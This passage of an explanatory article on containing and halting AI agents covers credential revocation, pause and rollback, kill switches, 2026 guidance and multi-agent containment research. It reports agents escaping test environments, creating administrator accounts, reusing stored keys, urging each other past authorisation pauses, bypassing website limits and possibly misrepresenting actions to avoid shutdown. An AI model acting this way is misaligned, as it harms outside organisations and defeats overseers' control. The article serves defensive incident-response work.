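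These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and they don't measure how often a narrow cut is enough in practice. The argument is sound, but separate credentials help only when the operator knows which ones an attacker has. Gainsight's misused tokens were already separate for each customer, yet Salesforce revoked all of them because it didn't know how far the theft had gone. Drift kept tokens for many customers where one intruder could reach them. A gateway that handles an organisation's credentials could become a similar target, and if an attacker took control of it, the operator would have to cut off every service behind it.

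Short token lifetimes have a similar weakness. A one-hour access token gives little protection if the attacker has also taken the refresh token. It is probably safest to issue a token for one task, with no refresh token, and to keep whatever can issue new tokens out of reach of both the agent and the supplier. Long tasks will then sometimes stop and wait for new permission.

### Signs that justify cutting off an integration

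A stolen credential is the clearest reason to cut off a whole integration. The best evidence of theft is a set of calls that appear in the service's log but not in the log of the agent's own software. Calls from unfamiliar addresses or while the agent was idle also suggest theft, though a supplier's move to new servers can look similar. If the supplier seems secure, the operator can revoke the credential, check how it leaked and issue a new one. The interruption may last only minutes.

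If the supplier may be compromised, the integration should stay off, because a new credential could be stolen like the old one. An announcement from the supplier is strong evidence of a compromise, and so is a warning from a service that connects to it. The operator should act on a credible warning without waiting for signs of misuse in their own logs. The attacker in the Drift incident was in Salesloft's systems for months before copying customers' data. Reconnecting is reasonable once someone has found the cause and checked the repair, but the integration should get fewer permissions than before. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, gave similar advice after the Gainsight incident. It also told firms to replace any passwords or keys stored in Salesforce fields that Gainsight could read.

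The evidence is weaker when several tools of one service start to misbehave together. If the search, read and update tools all return strange results, a fault in the service or its connection is more likely than three separate faults. But the cause may just be an outage. In July 2026, Salesforce's connection between agents and its marketing product failed for about six hours because Salesforce had retired a related service. The operator can pause the integration while checking the service's status page, and revoke credentials only if there is some sign of an attacker. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, lets administrators pause any MCP server immediately, for one connection or for everyone, according to Snyder.

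A single suspicious message usually doesn't justify cutting off the service that carried it, because outsiders could then disable a mail service, for example, just by sending one.

### The office assistant's integrations

Nothing in the office assistant's alert shows that its calendar, payment or mail service is compromised, or that anyone has stolen a credential. The operator should keep the temporary tool restrictions in place and compare the logs before cutting anything off.

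The calendar's log should record who created the entry. If it was an outsider's invitation, deleting it is enough and the calendar can stay connected. If it came from a colleague's account at an address the colleague never uses, the operator should disable that account and end its sessions rather than disconnect the calendar, because the assistant's own credentials may be fine.

The payment service's log matters more because it covers the most sensitive data. Suppose the assistant's software made one request for invoices, but the payment service recorded forty under the assistant's name. The operator should then cut off that integration immediately, starting with its permission to get new tokens, and replace its key at the payment service. The other integrations can continue if they have separate credentials and the operator finds no similar mismatch in their logs.

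If the calendar's supplier announces a breach, the operator should disconnect the calendar even if this particular entry was harmless. Many offices get their mail and calendar from the same company, so disconnecting the calendar may also stop the assistant's email unless the operator has already set up a separate app registration for each. Employees can still open their mail themselves. Any saved copy of the calendar will soon be out of date, so the assistant's software should either show the copy's date with every answer or stop answering questions about meetings.

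## When should the agent be halted, and who may halt it?

Cutting off an integration works when the operator knows which connection is dangerous. Often nobody knows yet, or the agent has several ways to cause the same harm. Halting the agent stops all of its tool calls, so the operator doesn't have to find the dangerous one first. It also stops the agent's useful work, and it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

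### Pausing, terminating and rolling back

A pause stops the agent before its next tool call but keeps its context, open files and place in the task. The operator can read the context while the agent waits, then let it continue. A pause suits an alert that may be false, because a false alarm then does little more than delay the task. However, any injected instruction stays in the context, so the operator has to remove it before resuming the agent.

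Terminating an agent ends its process, and the next session starts with an empty context, without the injected text or the unfinished work. The record of what the agent read is also lost unless the surrounding software saved a copy.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of the agent's instructions, tools or memory, or of the data it changed. May 2026 guidance from six national cyber agencies, including Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), recommends keeping earlier versions so that operators can return a system to known good behaviour. The operator has to pause or terminate the agent first, because a rollback doesn't stop it and it may damage the restored data. The operator also has to choose the right version. A copy of the office assistant's memory from this morning may already contain the injected instruction, while a copy from last month lacks weeks of useful notes.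 Rollback can't recall an email that has already left the company, and it is harder when other agents have used the bad data.

For most alerts, the operator should pause the agent, save a copy of its state, then decide whether to resume or terminate it. The main exception is malware on the machine that runs the agent, since an attacker who controls the machine may also control the pause. In that case, the operator has to stop the agent from outside, by isolating the machine and revoking the agent's credentials.

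### What a halt leaves behind

A halt affects the agent's own process, but much of what an agent does continues or remains elsewhere.

| What remains | Example from the office assistant | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Half-finished changes | It has moved two of five meetings | Finish or reverse the work by hand |
| Queued jobs | The mail service holds an email scheduled for 6 pm | Cancel the email at the mail service |
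| Valid tokens | The payment service still accepts the assistant's key | Revoke the key at the payment service |
| Poisoned memory | A saved note lists the stranger's address as the company's auditor | Remove the note before the next session |
| Missing evidence | Termination erased the calendar text from the context | Save the context before terminating |
| Other running agents | A sub-agent is still collecting invoices | Find and stop everything the assistant started |

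A half-finished change can be worse than a finished one or none at all. Suppose the operator terminates the assistant just after it asks the payment service to pay a supplier, but before the service replies. The assistant's log contains a request but no result. If an employee assumes the payment failed and repeats it, the supplier may be paid twice, so the employee needs to check the payment service's records before repeating it. Developers can reduce this problem by giving each payment a unique number, so that the service recognises a repeated request and ignores it.

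An operator can also wait for a safe stopping point, such as the end of the current payment, before pausing the agent. Waiting is reasonable when the agent is doing ordinary work and the alert concerns something else, but it is a mistake when the current action may be the harmful one.

Operators need to protect the evidence before an incident. The six agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Otherwise an agent may delete the best record of what happened before the operator halts it.

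### A restart at OpenAI

Three cases from AI laboratories in 2026 give some evidence about how halts work in practice. In each, the developer's own agents exceeded their limits without an outside attacker directing them, so the cases are more informative about stopping an agent than about detecting a hostile email or a hijacked service.

The first is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents had been using the package mirror, a shared software repository, to post requests and discoveries to one another. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of decisions.

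| Date | What OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test run didn't need to stop | The agents kept using the repository |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | By July 8, agents had a message board and internet access again |
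| July 19–20 | After a new alert, staff stopped the test and then blocked it from running anywhere | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all use and training of the main model involved, and of models derived from it | On July 29, staff shut down one more version from the same model family |

The July 5 shutdown interrupted the activity, which came back only after the tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the repository cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the board was, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. They treated the incident as a compromised repository and repaired the repository.

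Wiping the repository left the model and the tasks unchanged, so the restart brought back most of the conditions that had led to the problem. The main model had trained while agents were using the first message board. The tests also still included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

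Earlier agents had also stored keys in the repository, and ending their runs did not remove the keys. On July 19, agents using a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

The second shutdown came too late to protect Hugging Face. The agents had broken into its systems between July 11 and 13, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later. OpenAI's staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. This helped the two companies work out that they were investigating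 the same incident.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But a short stop on June 27, followed by the same repairs and the same restart, might only have delayed the intrusion. It would have been more useful to find out why the agents were using the repository this way before letting them continue. OpenAI was more cautious in later restarts: it approved each type of work separately, restricted network access, added monitoring, and didn't automatically resume even lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

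### An automatic stop that failed

OpenAI's next incident of this kind was on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) summarises the company's account in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

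The agent had roughly 160 minutes between the first successful question and the manual stop. A person had already acknowledged the alert before more than nine tenths of that time passed. Better detection would have saved at most 12 minutes, while a working automatic stop could have saved more than two hours. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds would make about 900 calls in two and a half hours.

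Stan doesn't explain why the manual stop took so long. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or they may have needed time to find the run or get permission to end it. Each explanation would need a different fix. An operator should treat a halt as complete only after checking that the agent has stopped making calls. The check should use the logs of the services the agent was calling, because the software meant to stop it may wrongly report success.

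OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models. According to Stan, the pause covered all training, testing and tool use, and the company said it wouldn't resume training the model involved. Pausing so much more than the one run makes sense if the stop mechanism that failed also protected other runs, since a fault in a shared safety control affects every agent that depends on it, including agents that haven't raised an alert.

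### Anthropic turns off the live web

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around sites' restrictions, in tests and in internal use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

Cutting live web access for every internal evaluation was broader than stopping only the agents that had misbehaved, but narrower than stopping the models, because evaluations that didn't need the live web could continue. The measure suited the harm, which had reached outsiders through live websites. Without live access, no model under evaluation can submit a form to a real organisation, whatever it tries to do.

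Anthropic loses some realism with this measure, because saved copies of websites don't react as live ones do. The measure also doesn't cover internal use, where some of the incidents happened. The case is weak evidence that removing one capability works as well as a halt, because Southern gives no results from after the change. But it does show that when many agents misuse a capability, an operator can remove that capability instead of shutting them all down.

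Anthropic also stops individual runs automatically. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code's auto mode is more lenient and lets the agent continue after one refusal. The difference is reasonable, because a developer can usually repeat a test run easily, while an interrupted user loses work. An escape attempt is also much stronger evidence of trouble than a refused command.

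### When a halt is worth its cost

A halt is most useful when the operator can't name the tool or connection that needs blocking. That is often the case with an agent that can run arbitrary code, because closing one route leaves many others. Some behaviour should also lead to a halt even if each single action looks minor:

- The agent tries another route to the same result after a refusal.
- It changes, or tries to change, its own permissions, logs or monitoring.
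- It creates accounts, or leaves instructions for later sessions, that its task doesn't require.
- It continues to act after a narrower measure should have stopped it.

The OpenAI agents did most of these things over several weeks. These signs are useful even before anyone knows whether an attacker, a poisoned tool or the model itself is responsible.

Halting the agent is usually the wrong response to a single suspicious message or a stolen credential, and sometimes stopping is dangerous. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database unusable. Its operator needs a prepared way to finish or reverse the job without the agent.

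ServiceNow, the workflow software company, presents containment as a graduated response that should depend on risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*). This is a vendor's view, but it is a useful correction to ranking agents by risk alone. Two agents with the same permissions can deserve different treatment if one prepares a weekly newsletter and the other releases hospital supplies.

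### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Software can stop an agent within seconds, at any hour. It also makes mistakes faster than people can correct them, as happened in a test where Microsoft Defender disabled all 18 accounts on a network. An on-call employee can weigh the circumstances but may know little about the agent's work. The agent's owner, the person or team that uses it and answers for its results, knows the work best but may be asleep, and has a reason to keep the agent running.

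One workable arrangement gives each of them a different power.

| Who decides | What they may do without asking anyone |
|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Pause one agent for a limited time and alert the on-call person |
| On-call person | Pause or terminate any agent, including all agents of one type |
| Agent's owner | Pause the agent at any time; resume it after a false alert |
| Owner and security team together | Restart the agent after a real compromise |
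| Senior executive | Keep many agents off for a long period; approve a restart after serious harm |

Stopping an agent should need less permission than restarting it. If someone pauses the office assistant by mistake, some messages are delayed and the owner can end the pause in the morning, but a mistaken restart can repeat the whole incident, as OpenAI's did on July 7. Having to find a manager before stopping an agent also loses time when stopping helps most.

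The on-call person needs written criteria as well as permission. OpenAI's staff on June 27 investigated the alert, linked it to the message board and judged that the run could continue. The technical report doesn't mention any rule that required them to stop it. A rule such as "stop any run in which agents communicate through an unapproved channel" would have removed the need for a judgement. It would also have stopped some harmless runs, but a test run is easy to repeat. The same rule might be too strict for an agent that serves customers.

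Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at AWS, advises companies to build a containment decision tree before an incident. It should establish what the company can isolate without breaking its live services, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. The second question is easy to neglect because an on-call person can often see what a halt will interrupt, while the harm from waiting is uncertain. A written estimate of that harm makes hesitation less likely.

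The agent shouldn't make the final decision about whether to halt. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The six agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Training agents to stop when they should is still worthwhile, and OpenAI plans to do it. A passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* describes graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, operators will need to halt agents less often, but they will still need a control that works when an agent doesn't stop itself.

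Suppose an automatic rule pauses the office assistant at 2 am, after a second attempt to send invoices outside the company. The on-call person saves the context and cancels any of the assistant's scheduled emails that have attachments, without needing the owner's permission. At 8 am the owner reviews what the assistant was doing and tells colleagues that the company's own controls stopped it. The assistant restarts only after the owner and the security team have removed the calendar entry and checked the assistant's memory.

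### The US guidance of October 2026

After a summer in which several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

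The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several deal directly with halting:

- Companies should write a policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and build software that can enforce it automatically.
- They should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after an incident or a near-miss.
- They should agree in advance on the signs of an incident and on how to score its severity.
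- They should run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.
- Before agents resume, companies should verify and strengthen the containment.

The last of these addresses the July 7 failure. A drill might have revealed the September 20 fault if participants had tried to stop a running agent and not just discussed who would do it. The agencies list collecting evidence and shutting down activity as separate practices.

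Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want executives to learn about the relevant risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is sensible for a restart after serious harm, but it could be harmful in an emergency if staff thought they had to wait for an executive before stopping the work. A company can avoid this by letting on-call staff stop the work and having executives review the decision afterwards.

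Johnson also reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because people can't read that much data. A company can use AI to search the logs and raise alerts, use ordinary software to enforce the halt, and give a person a separate way to trigger it.

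The document covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This excludes prompt injections, whose results the agencies explicitly treat as instructed actions. NSA (2026) lists unauthorised network activity, data removal and compromised systems as typical harms. An office assistant that follows an injected instruction could cause the same harms, so its operator can still use the advice on stopping and recovery, but needs other guidance on finding the attacker's text and blocking the way it got in.

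Parnes (2026) argued in December, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did consider victims. One of their ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and in another item they tell companies to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary and address the companies that run the agents. Victims can't stop someone else's agent; they can only block it from their own systems and try to reach the operator, if they can work out who that is.

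The July incident supports part of this criticism. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data, without knowing that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's repository. With a well-known reporting channel, the companies might have made the connection sooner, though this depends on when Hugging Face found the address. Companies that run agents could make such reports easier by clearly labeling their agents' traffic and including a contact address that someone monitors at all hours.

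### The six agencies' guidance of May 2026

The earlier guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, comes from agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. It fits the office assistant's situation more closely because it covers outside attackers and is written for organisations that use agents as well as those that develop them.

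The agencies recommend that, by default, an agent stop in uncertain situations and refer them to a person. They also recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and monitoring that can trigger a pause. People should be able to interrupt a task while it is running. However, agents should keep some of their functions when others fail.

Operators can follow all of these recommendations if they treat them as steps and don't take every "stop" to mean halting the whole agent. The office assistant can stop and ask about the suspicious email, continue to answer questions about tomorrow's meetings with reduced permissions, and halt completely if it tries to send the invoices again. The agencies don't set out these steps or say how much evidence each one needs, so operators have to set the thresholds themselves.

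Under the guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, based on an action's potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it. Organisations should also assign responsibility for errors and for the risk as a whole. Doing so beforehand saves time during an incident because the organisation already knows who owns each agent.

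The agencies' broader advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and to put resilience and reversibility before efficiency. Many companies already use agents beyond those limits. The advice is still relevant to halting, because how disruptive a halt is depends on choices the company made earlier. A company will hesitate to halt an agent that has become its only way to pay suppliers, but a halt is just an inconvenience if staff can still make payments by hand.

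### How far a kill switch can be relied on

A kill switch shuts an AI system down completely. After the July incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the US Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill that would leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

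Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough. Companies run large models in data centres around the world, which engineers design so that no single failure stops the service. A company may not control every data centre that runs its model. OpenAI's experience suggests that a shutdown can be incomplete even within one company. It had reported that all work with the July model's family was shut down by July 23, but found another version six days later.

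There are other reasons not to rely on a switch. It does nothing until someone notices a problem, and OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion about a week late. The switch can also fail, as it did in September. Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its scheduled jobs, revoke its stored keys or undo the harm it has done. A company that treats the switch as its main protection may give its agents broader access because it assumes it can always stop them in time.

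Most of these objections are correct, but they apply more to some systems than to others. The operator of an office assistant only has to stop one agent from acting, by refusing its tool calls and revoking its credentials. The model can go on serving other customers. This is much easier than shutting down a model in every data centre, provided that all the agent's actions pass through something the operator controls. If an outside provider hosts the agent, the operator should find out before an incident whether it can stop the agent itself or has to ask the provider, and how long that takes at night.

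The September failure is a reason to keep the switch and test it. The alert worked and a person responded within minutes, so a reliable stop would have ended the incident early. A manual stop eventually ended the run. An operator can test the switch with a harmless agent that keeps calling a test service. Someone on call triggers the halt, and the operator measures how long the service keeps receiving calls. The operator should also run the test with the automatic stop disabled, so that the on-call person has to find the agent, confirm that it is still running and stop it another way.

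## What if other agents have already used the bad data?

Halting one agent is enough only while the bad data stays with that agent. Many companies run several agents that share documents, memory and results. Suppose the office assistant copies the stranger's address into a shared briefing as a supplier's new contact. A purchasing agent that reads the briefing may send an order to that address without opening the calendar entry. Stopping only the office assistant wouldn't prevent this. Stopping every agent would, but it would also interrupt agents that never read the briefing.

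### How far one error travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They planted one false claim, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually repeated the claim or relied on it, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

In two frameworks where a manager hands out the work, an error planted in the manager spread to every agent. When the error started in a worker, the infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. Errors also affected more work when intervention came later. On average, the error had affected one round of work when intervention came at the second step, and 3.9 rounds when it came at the sixth.

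*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports somewhat less spread in a chain of four agents. Bad data planted only in the first agent reached the final output in 75 of 100 unprotected runs and contaminated all four agents in 39.

Adding an agent to check the others' work may not help if it reads the same data. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested three agents that shared a memory store in which one fact had been revoked. The reviewing agent answered its own question about company policy and never saw the first agent's proposal. From 2,430 runs, the paper concluded that review doesn't work as a containment boundary. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that a fact is right, unless they got it from separate sources.

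### Removing the agent that caused it

Two systems from 2025 are designed to stop the spread by finding the faulty agent. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the messages between agents after each round of discussion. A neural network trained on earlier attacks estimates which agents an attacker has compromised. The system then cuts those agents' outgoing links, so no other agent receives their messages in the next round.

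In one test, agents based on GPT-4o-mini answered common-sense questions in a chain. After three rounds, 45.9% of the agents were giving wrong or malicious answers without G-Safeguard, and 27.5% with it. It also worked on larger teams than it was trained on, reducing the share from 50.8% to 11.5% among 65 agents. It occasionally made things worse, mostly in attacks through tools. The researchers acknowledge that some other agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

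*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) is stricter and removes the agent itself. It trains a model to reconstruct the normal pattern of a discussion, then in each round removes the agent whose messages fit that pattern worst. In one example, four agents disagreed about a maths problem. The system removed a malicious agent and then one that had made an error, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer.

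GPT-4o teams with one malicious agent answered 72.1% of maths problems correctly when using GUARDIAN, compared with 45.2% when debating without a defence and 70.3% when using an existing method that selects the most useful agents. But these teams had only three to seven agents, all answering the same question, so losing one made little difference. In a company, the agent that GUARDIAN removes might be the only one that can process invoices. The tests also didn't include outside actions such as payments, where a single mistake before the agent is removed can do lasting harm.

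### Recording who read what

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces which agents have read the output named in an alert, then blocks only the actions that the output could influence. The paper provides the most direct experimental comparison of narrow and broad containment among several agents.

Each machine in the system runs a control program that agents must use to send messages, share files and command devices. The agents never hold the devices' credentials. The control program logs each event in order, and a central coordinator combines the logs into a graph of tasks and pieces of data, where an arrow from one to another means the first could have influenced the second.

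When an alert identifies a bad output, the coordinator follows the arrows forward. A task is tainted if it read data after that data became tainted. Suppose the office assistant adds the false address to the briefing at 10:00. A purchasing agent that reads the briefing at 10:05 is tainted, but a reporting agent that read the earlier version at 9:40 isn't. The coordinator then traces what the purchasing agent has written since 10:05 and which agents have read it.

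The record also links an agent's successive turns when they share a conversation or memory, because what the agent reads in one turn can affect the next. If an agent doesn't declare which of its inputs it used, Airlock treats them all as used. This marks more than the bad data affected, but less than capability attenuation, which restricts an agent after it reads any untrusted text.

Airlock's simpler response is full quarantine. It pauses every tainted task, blocks anything those tasks try to send, and holds the tainted files and any actions waiting to run. Agents outside the trace keep running.

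### A bad schedule, an assistant and a lamp

Zhan and colleagues illustrate the choices with a small smart-home service. A planning agent writes a device schedule once, at the start, and the schedule contains an error. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and sometimes switches a desk lamp. A third agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

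In one version of the test, the alert comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks are tainted and seven wrong lamp commands have gone through. Another 13 can still be prevented, and the first of these is due 7.6 seconds later. The table gives the average results after this late alert.

| Measure | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Commands from the unrelated automation |
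|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard would | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the planner's output achieves nothing here, because the assistant already has the schedule in its memory. Cancelling commands that are waiting to run would also do little. In Airlock's seven other test workflows, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions when a late alert fired, and the other 75 would come from work that hadn't started.

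The optimised cut, Airlock's more selective response, withdraws the assistant's permission to command devices but lets it keep answering. In this test, the assistant's answers were wrong. Airlock allowed them because the researchers had classified device commands as protected and answers as unprotected. A company whose employees rely on those answers would be better off using full quarantine or classifying answers as a protected effect.

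When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest measure, blocking the planner's output, worked best. It prevented every wrong lamp command, and the assistant answered all 45 later questions correctly. Both Airlock responses also protected the lamp, but each averaged only nine correct answers, because the block took effect before the assistant's first read in just one run out of five. If an operator can see that no agent has read the bad data yet, they should block it immediately and do the more complicated calculation later.

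### Choosing the cheapest set of switches

The optimised cut treats containment as a minimum cut, a standard network problem. Airlock maps the work currently running, with tainted tasks at one end, protected effects such as lamp commands at the other, and links between them for the events that could happen next. Each switch removes certain links and carries a penalty. The controller must find the set of switches with the lowest total penalty that leaves no route from tainted work to a protected effect.

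Suppose the assistant can send new lamp commands and has also scheduled one for later. With invented costs, the options might be:

| Switch | What it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the assistant | All its lamp commands and all its answers | 10 |
| Block the lamp for everyone | All lamp commands, including other agents' | 3 |
| Withdraw the assistant's permission to command devices | Its new lamp commands | 0.5 |
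| Hold the scheduled command | That command only | 0.01 |

Holding the scheduled command has the lowest weight of any switch, but the assistant could still send a new one. Pausing the assistant or blocking the lamp closes both routes, but either has a higher weight. The minimum cut withdraws the permission and holds the scheduled command, with a total weight of 0.51.

Airlock estimates how much healthy work each switch would interrupt, including requests that a long-running service expects to receive. Interrupting tainted work adds nothing to the estimate. If the estimates are wrong, the controller may choose an unnecessarily disruptive set of switches, but that set must still close every route. The estimates were poor predictors, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the work a cut was expected to interrupt and the work actually lost. This was partly because Airlock assumed that withdrawing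 an idle agent's permissions would interrupt almost nothing, even when that agent had work planned.

In general, this problem can take impractically long to solve exactly, because one switch may remove links in several places. Airlock usually avoids this because the switches for one agent are nested. For example, pausing a task stops everything it sends, including everything it sends under any one permission. When the switches are nested, a single standard calculation finds the exact answer in well under a millisecond. If several agents share a credential, the switches are no longer nested and the controller needs a slower method. This is another reason to give each agent its own credential.

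### Measures that arrive too late

A switch is useless against an action that happens before the switch takes effect. Airlock therefore gives a switch credit for stopping an action only if

time now + 50 milliseconds + delay at that machine < earliest time of the action

The 50 milliseconds allow for planning, and the default delay is 400 milliseconds. Withdrawing a permission would not count as stopping a lamp command due in 300 milliseconds, but it would count for one due in 7.6 seconds. Without this rule, the controller might choose a less disruptive switch that would act too late and leave out a more disruptive one that could still act in time.

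Zhan and colleagues tested the rule by slowing the control messages. With a four-second delay, the cut let one harmful action through in 12 runs when it ignored timing and none when it followed the rule. A difference of one run is weak evidence, although the reason for the rule is clear enough. The delay estimate can also be too low. In the main tests, 1% of control messages at the busiest machine took about 2.3 seconds or longer, far more than the default assumes.

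### Holding broadly, then releasing

Agents keep working while the controller calculates, and logs from different machines can arrive in the wrong order. An agent may have read the bad data a moment ago without the coordinator having received the record. Airlock deals with this by holding more than it expects to need and releasing the excess later:

1. The controller calculates a first cut and applies it. It also labels all the work that the bad data might still reach, so that each machine holds new events from that work. If a harmful action is due very soon, the controller holds everything it can that leaves tainted work.
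2. Each machine confirms that the switches are on and sends its log up to the moment of confirmation. The controller updates the list of tainted work and checks that no route to a protected effect remains.
3. The controller calculates the cheapest cut again from the updated record. It releases each temporary hold only if the remaining switches still close every route.

The second step usually finished within 0.18 seconds of the alert, and within 0.55 seconds in nine runs out of ten. The researchers prove that, if their assumptions hold, no tainted action can reach a protected effect after the second step finishes. The proof doesn't cover actions between the alert and that point. When they left out the labels in a simplified model of the procedure, harmful actions got through in 31 of 400 runs, so there is a reason for the broad hold.

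*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) applies the same order to agents' memory. When a record turns out to be wrong, the system withdraws every summary, cached answer and learned procedure derived from it. It then rebuilds some of them and restores only those that pass a check. In both cases, briefly withholding too much is easier to correct than missing an error that then spreads.

### How Airlock compared with existing controls

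The evaluation covers 1,832 runs on a test network, 161 runs of a physical smart-home application with language models, and 24,266 simulation records. In the main comparisons on the test network, scripted programs stood in for language models so that every control faced the same errors. Every control also received the same alert, which named the true source.

A run counted as clean if no action based on the bad data reached a protected destination after the alert. The researchers also measured how much of the healthy work at risk of interruption finished without anyone having to repeat it. They compared Airlock with the built-in controls of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a popular framework.

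| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: roll back and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

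Cancelling the faulty agent failed in 30 of the 42 runs because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling all agents always worked but lost all the work at risk. Both Airlock responses avoided this trade-off, which is strong evidence for tracing which agents read what, at least when the alert identifies the right source.

LangGraph rolled back to a point before the error and reran the later steps. In the median run, it eventually completed all the healthy work, but it also repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) also found that replaying an agent's work can double its outside effects, so rollback is safe only with services that ignore repeated requests.

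The physical application tested whether real language models would behave the same way. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar with one false booking. In every run with the false booking, the agent that read it accepted it. Without containment, runs with the local model Qwen produced 60 wrong lamp commands and room announcements after the alert. With either Airlock response, none of the models took a wrong action after the alert.

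In the tests where the error started with the planning agent, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly, because only one question concerned the affected room. Keeping a tainted assistant running worked well here because the error affected only one fact. It had worked badly in the earlier service, where the error spoiled every answer.

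### How much of the benefit comes from the optimisation?

The evidence doesn't clearly show that the optimised cut is better than full quarantine, despite the medians of 83% and 100%. Across 36 matched pairs of runs, the average difference was only 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A larger test on Airlock's own runtime found a difference of 4.3 points, which was also not statistically significant.

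That test compared several other measures over 54 runs. Stopping all work that the original plan placed downstream of the source was clean in every run but kept a median of only 38% of the healthy work. A simple version of tracing, which held tainted files and actions without pausing any agents, was also clean in every run and kept 94%. A method that picked switches one at a time, without looking for the best combination, kept 100%. Zhan and colleagues had predicted in an internal log that the optimised cut would contain more runs than simple tracing when errors spread aggressively, but the two did equally well in this test.

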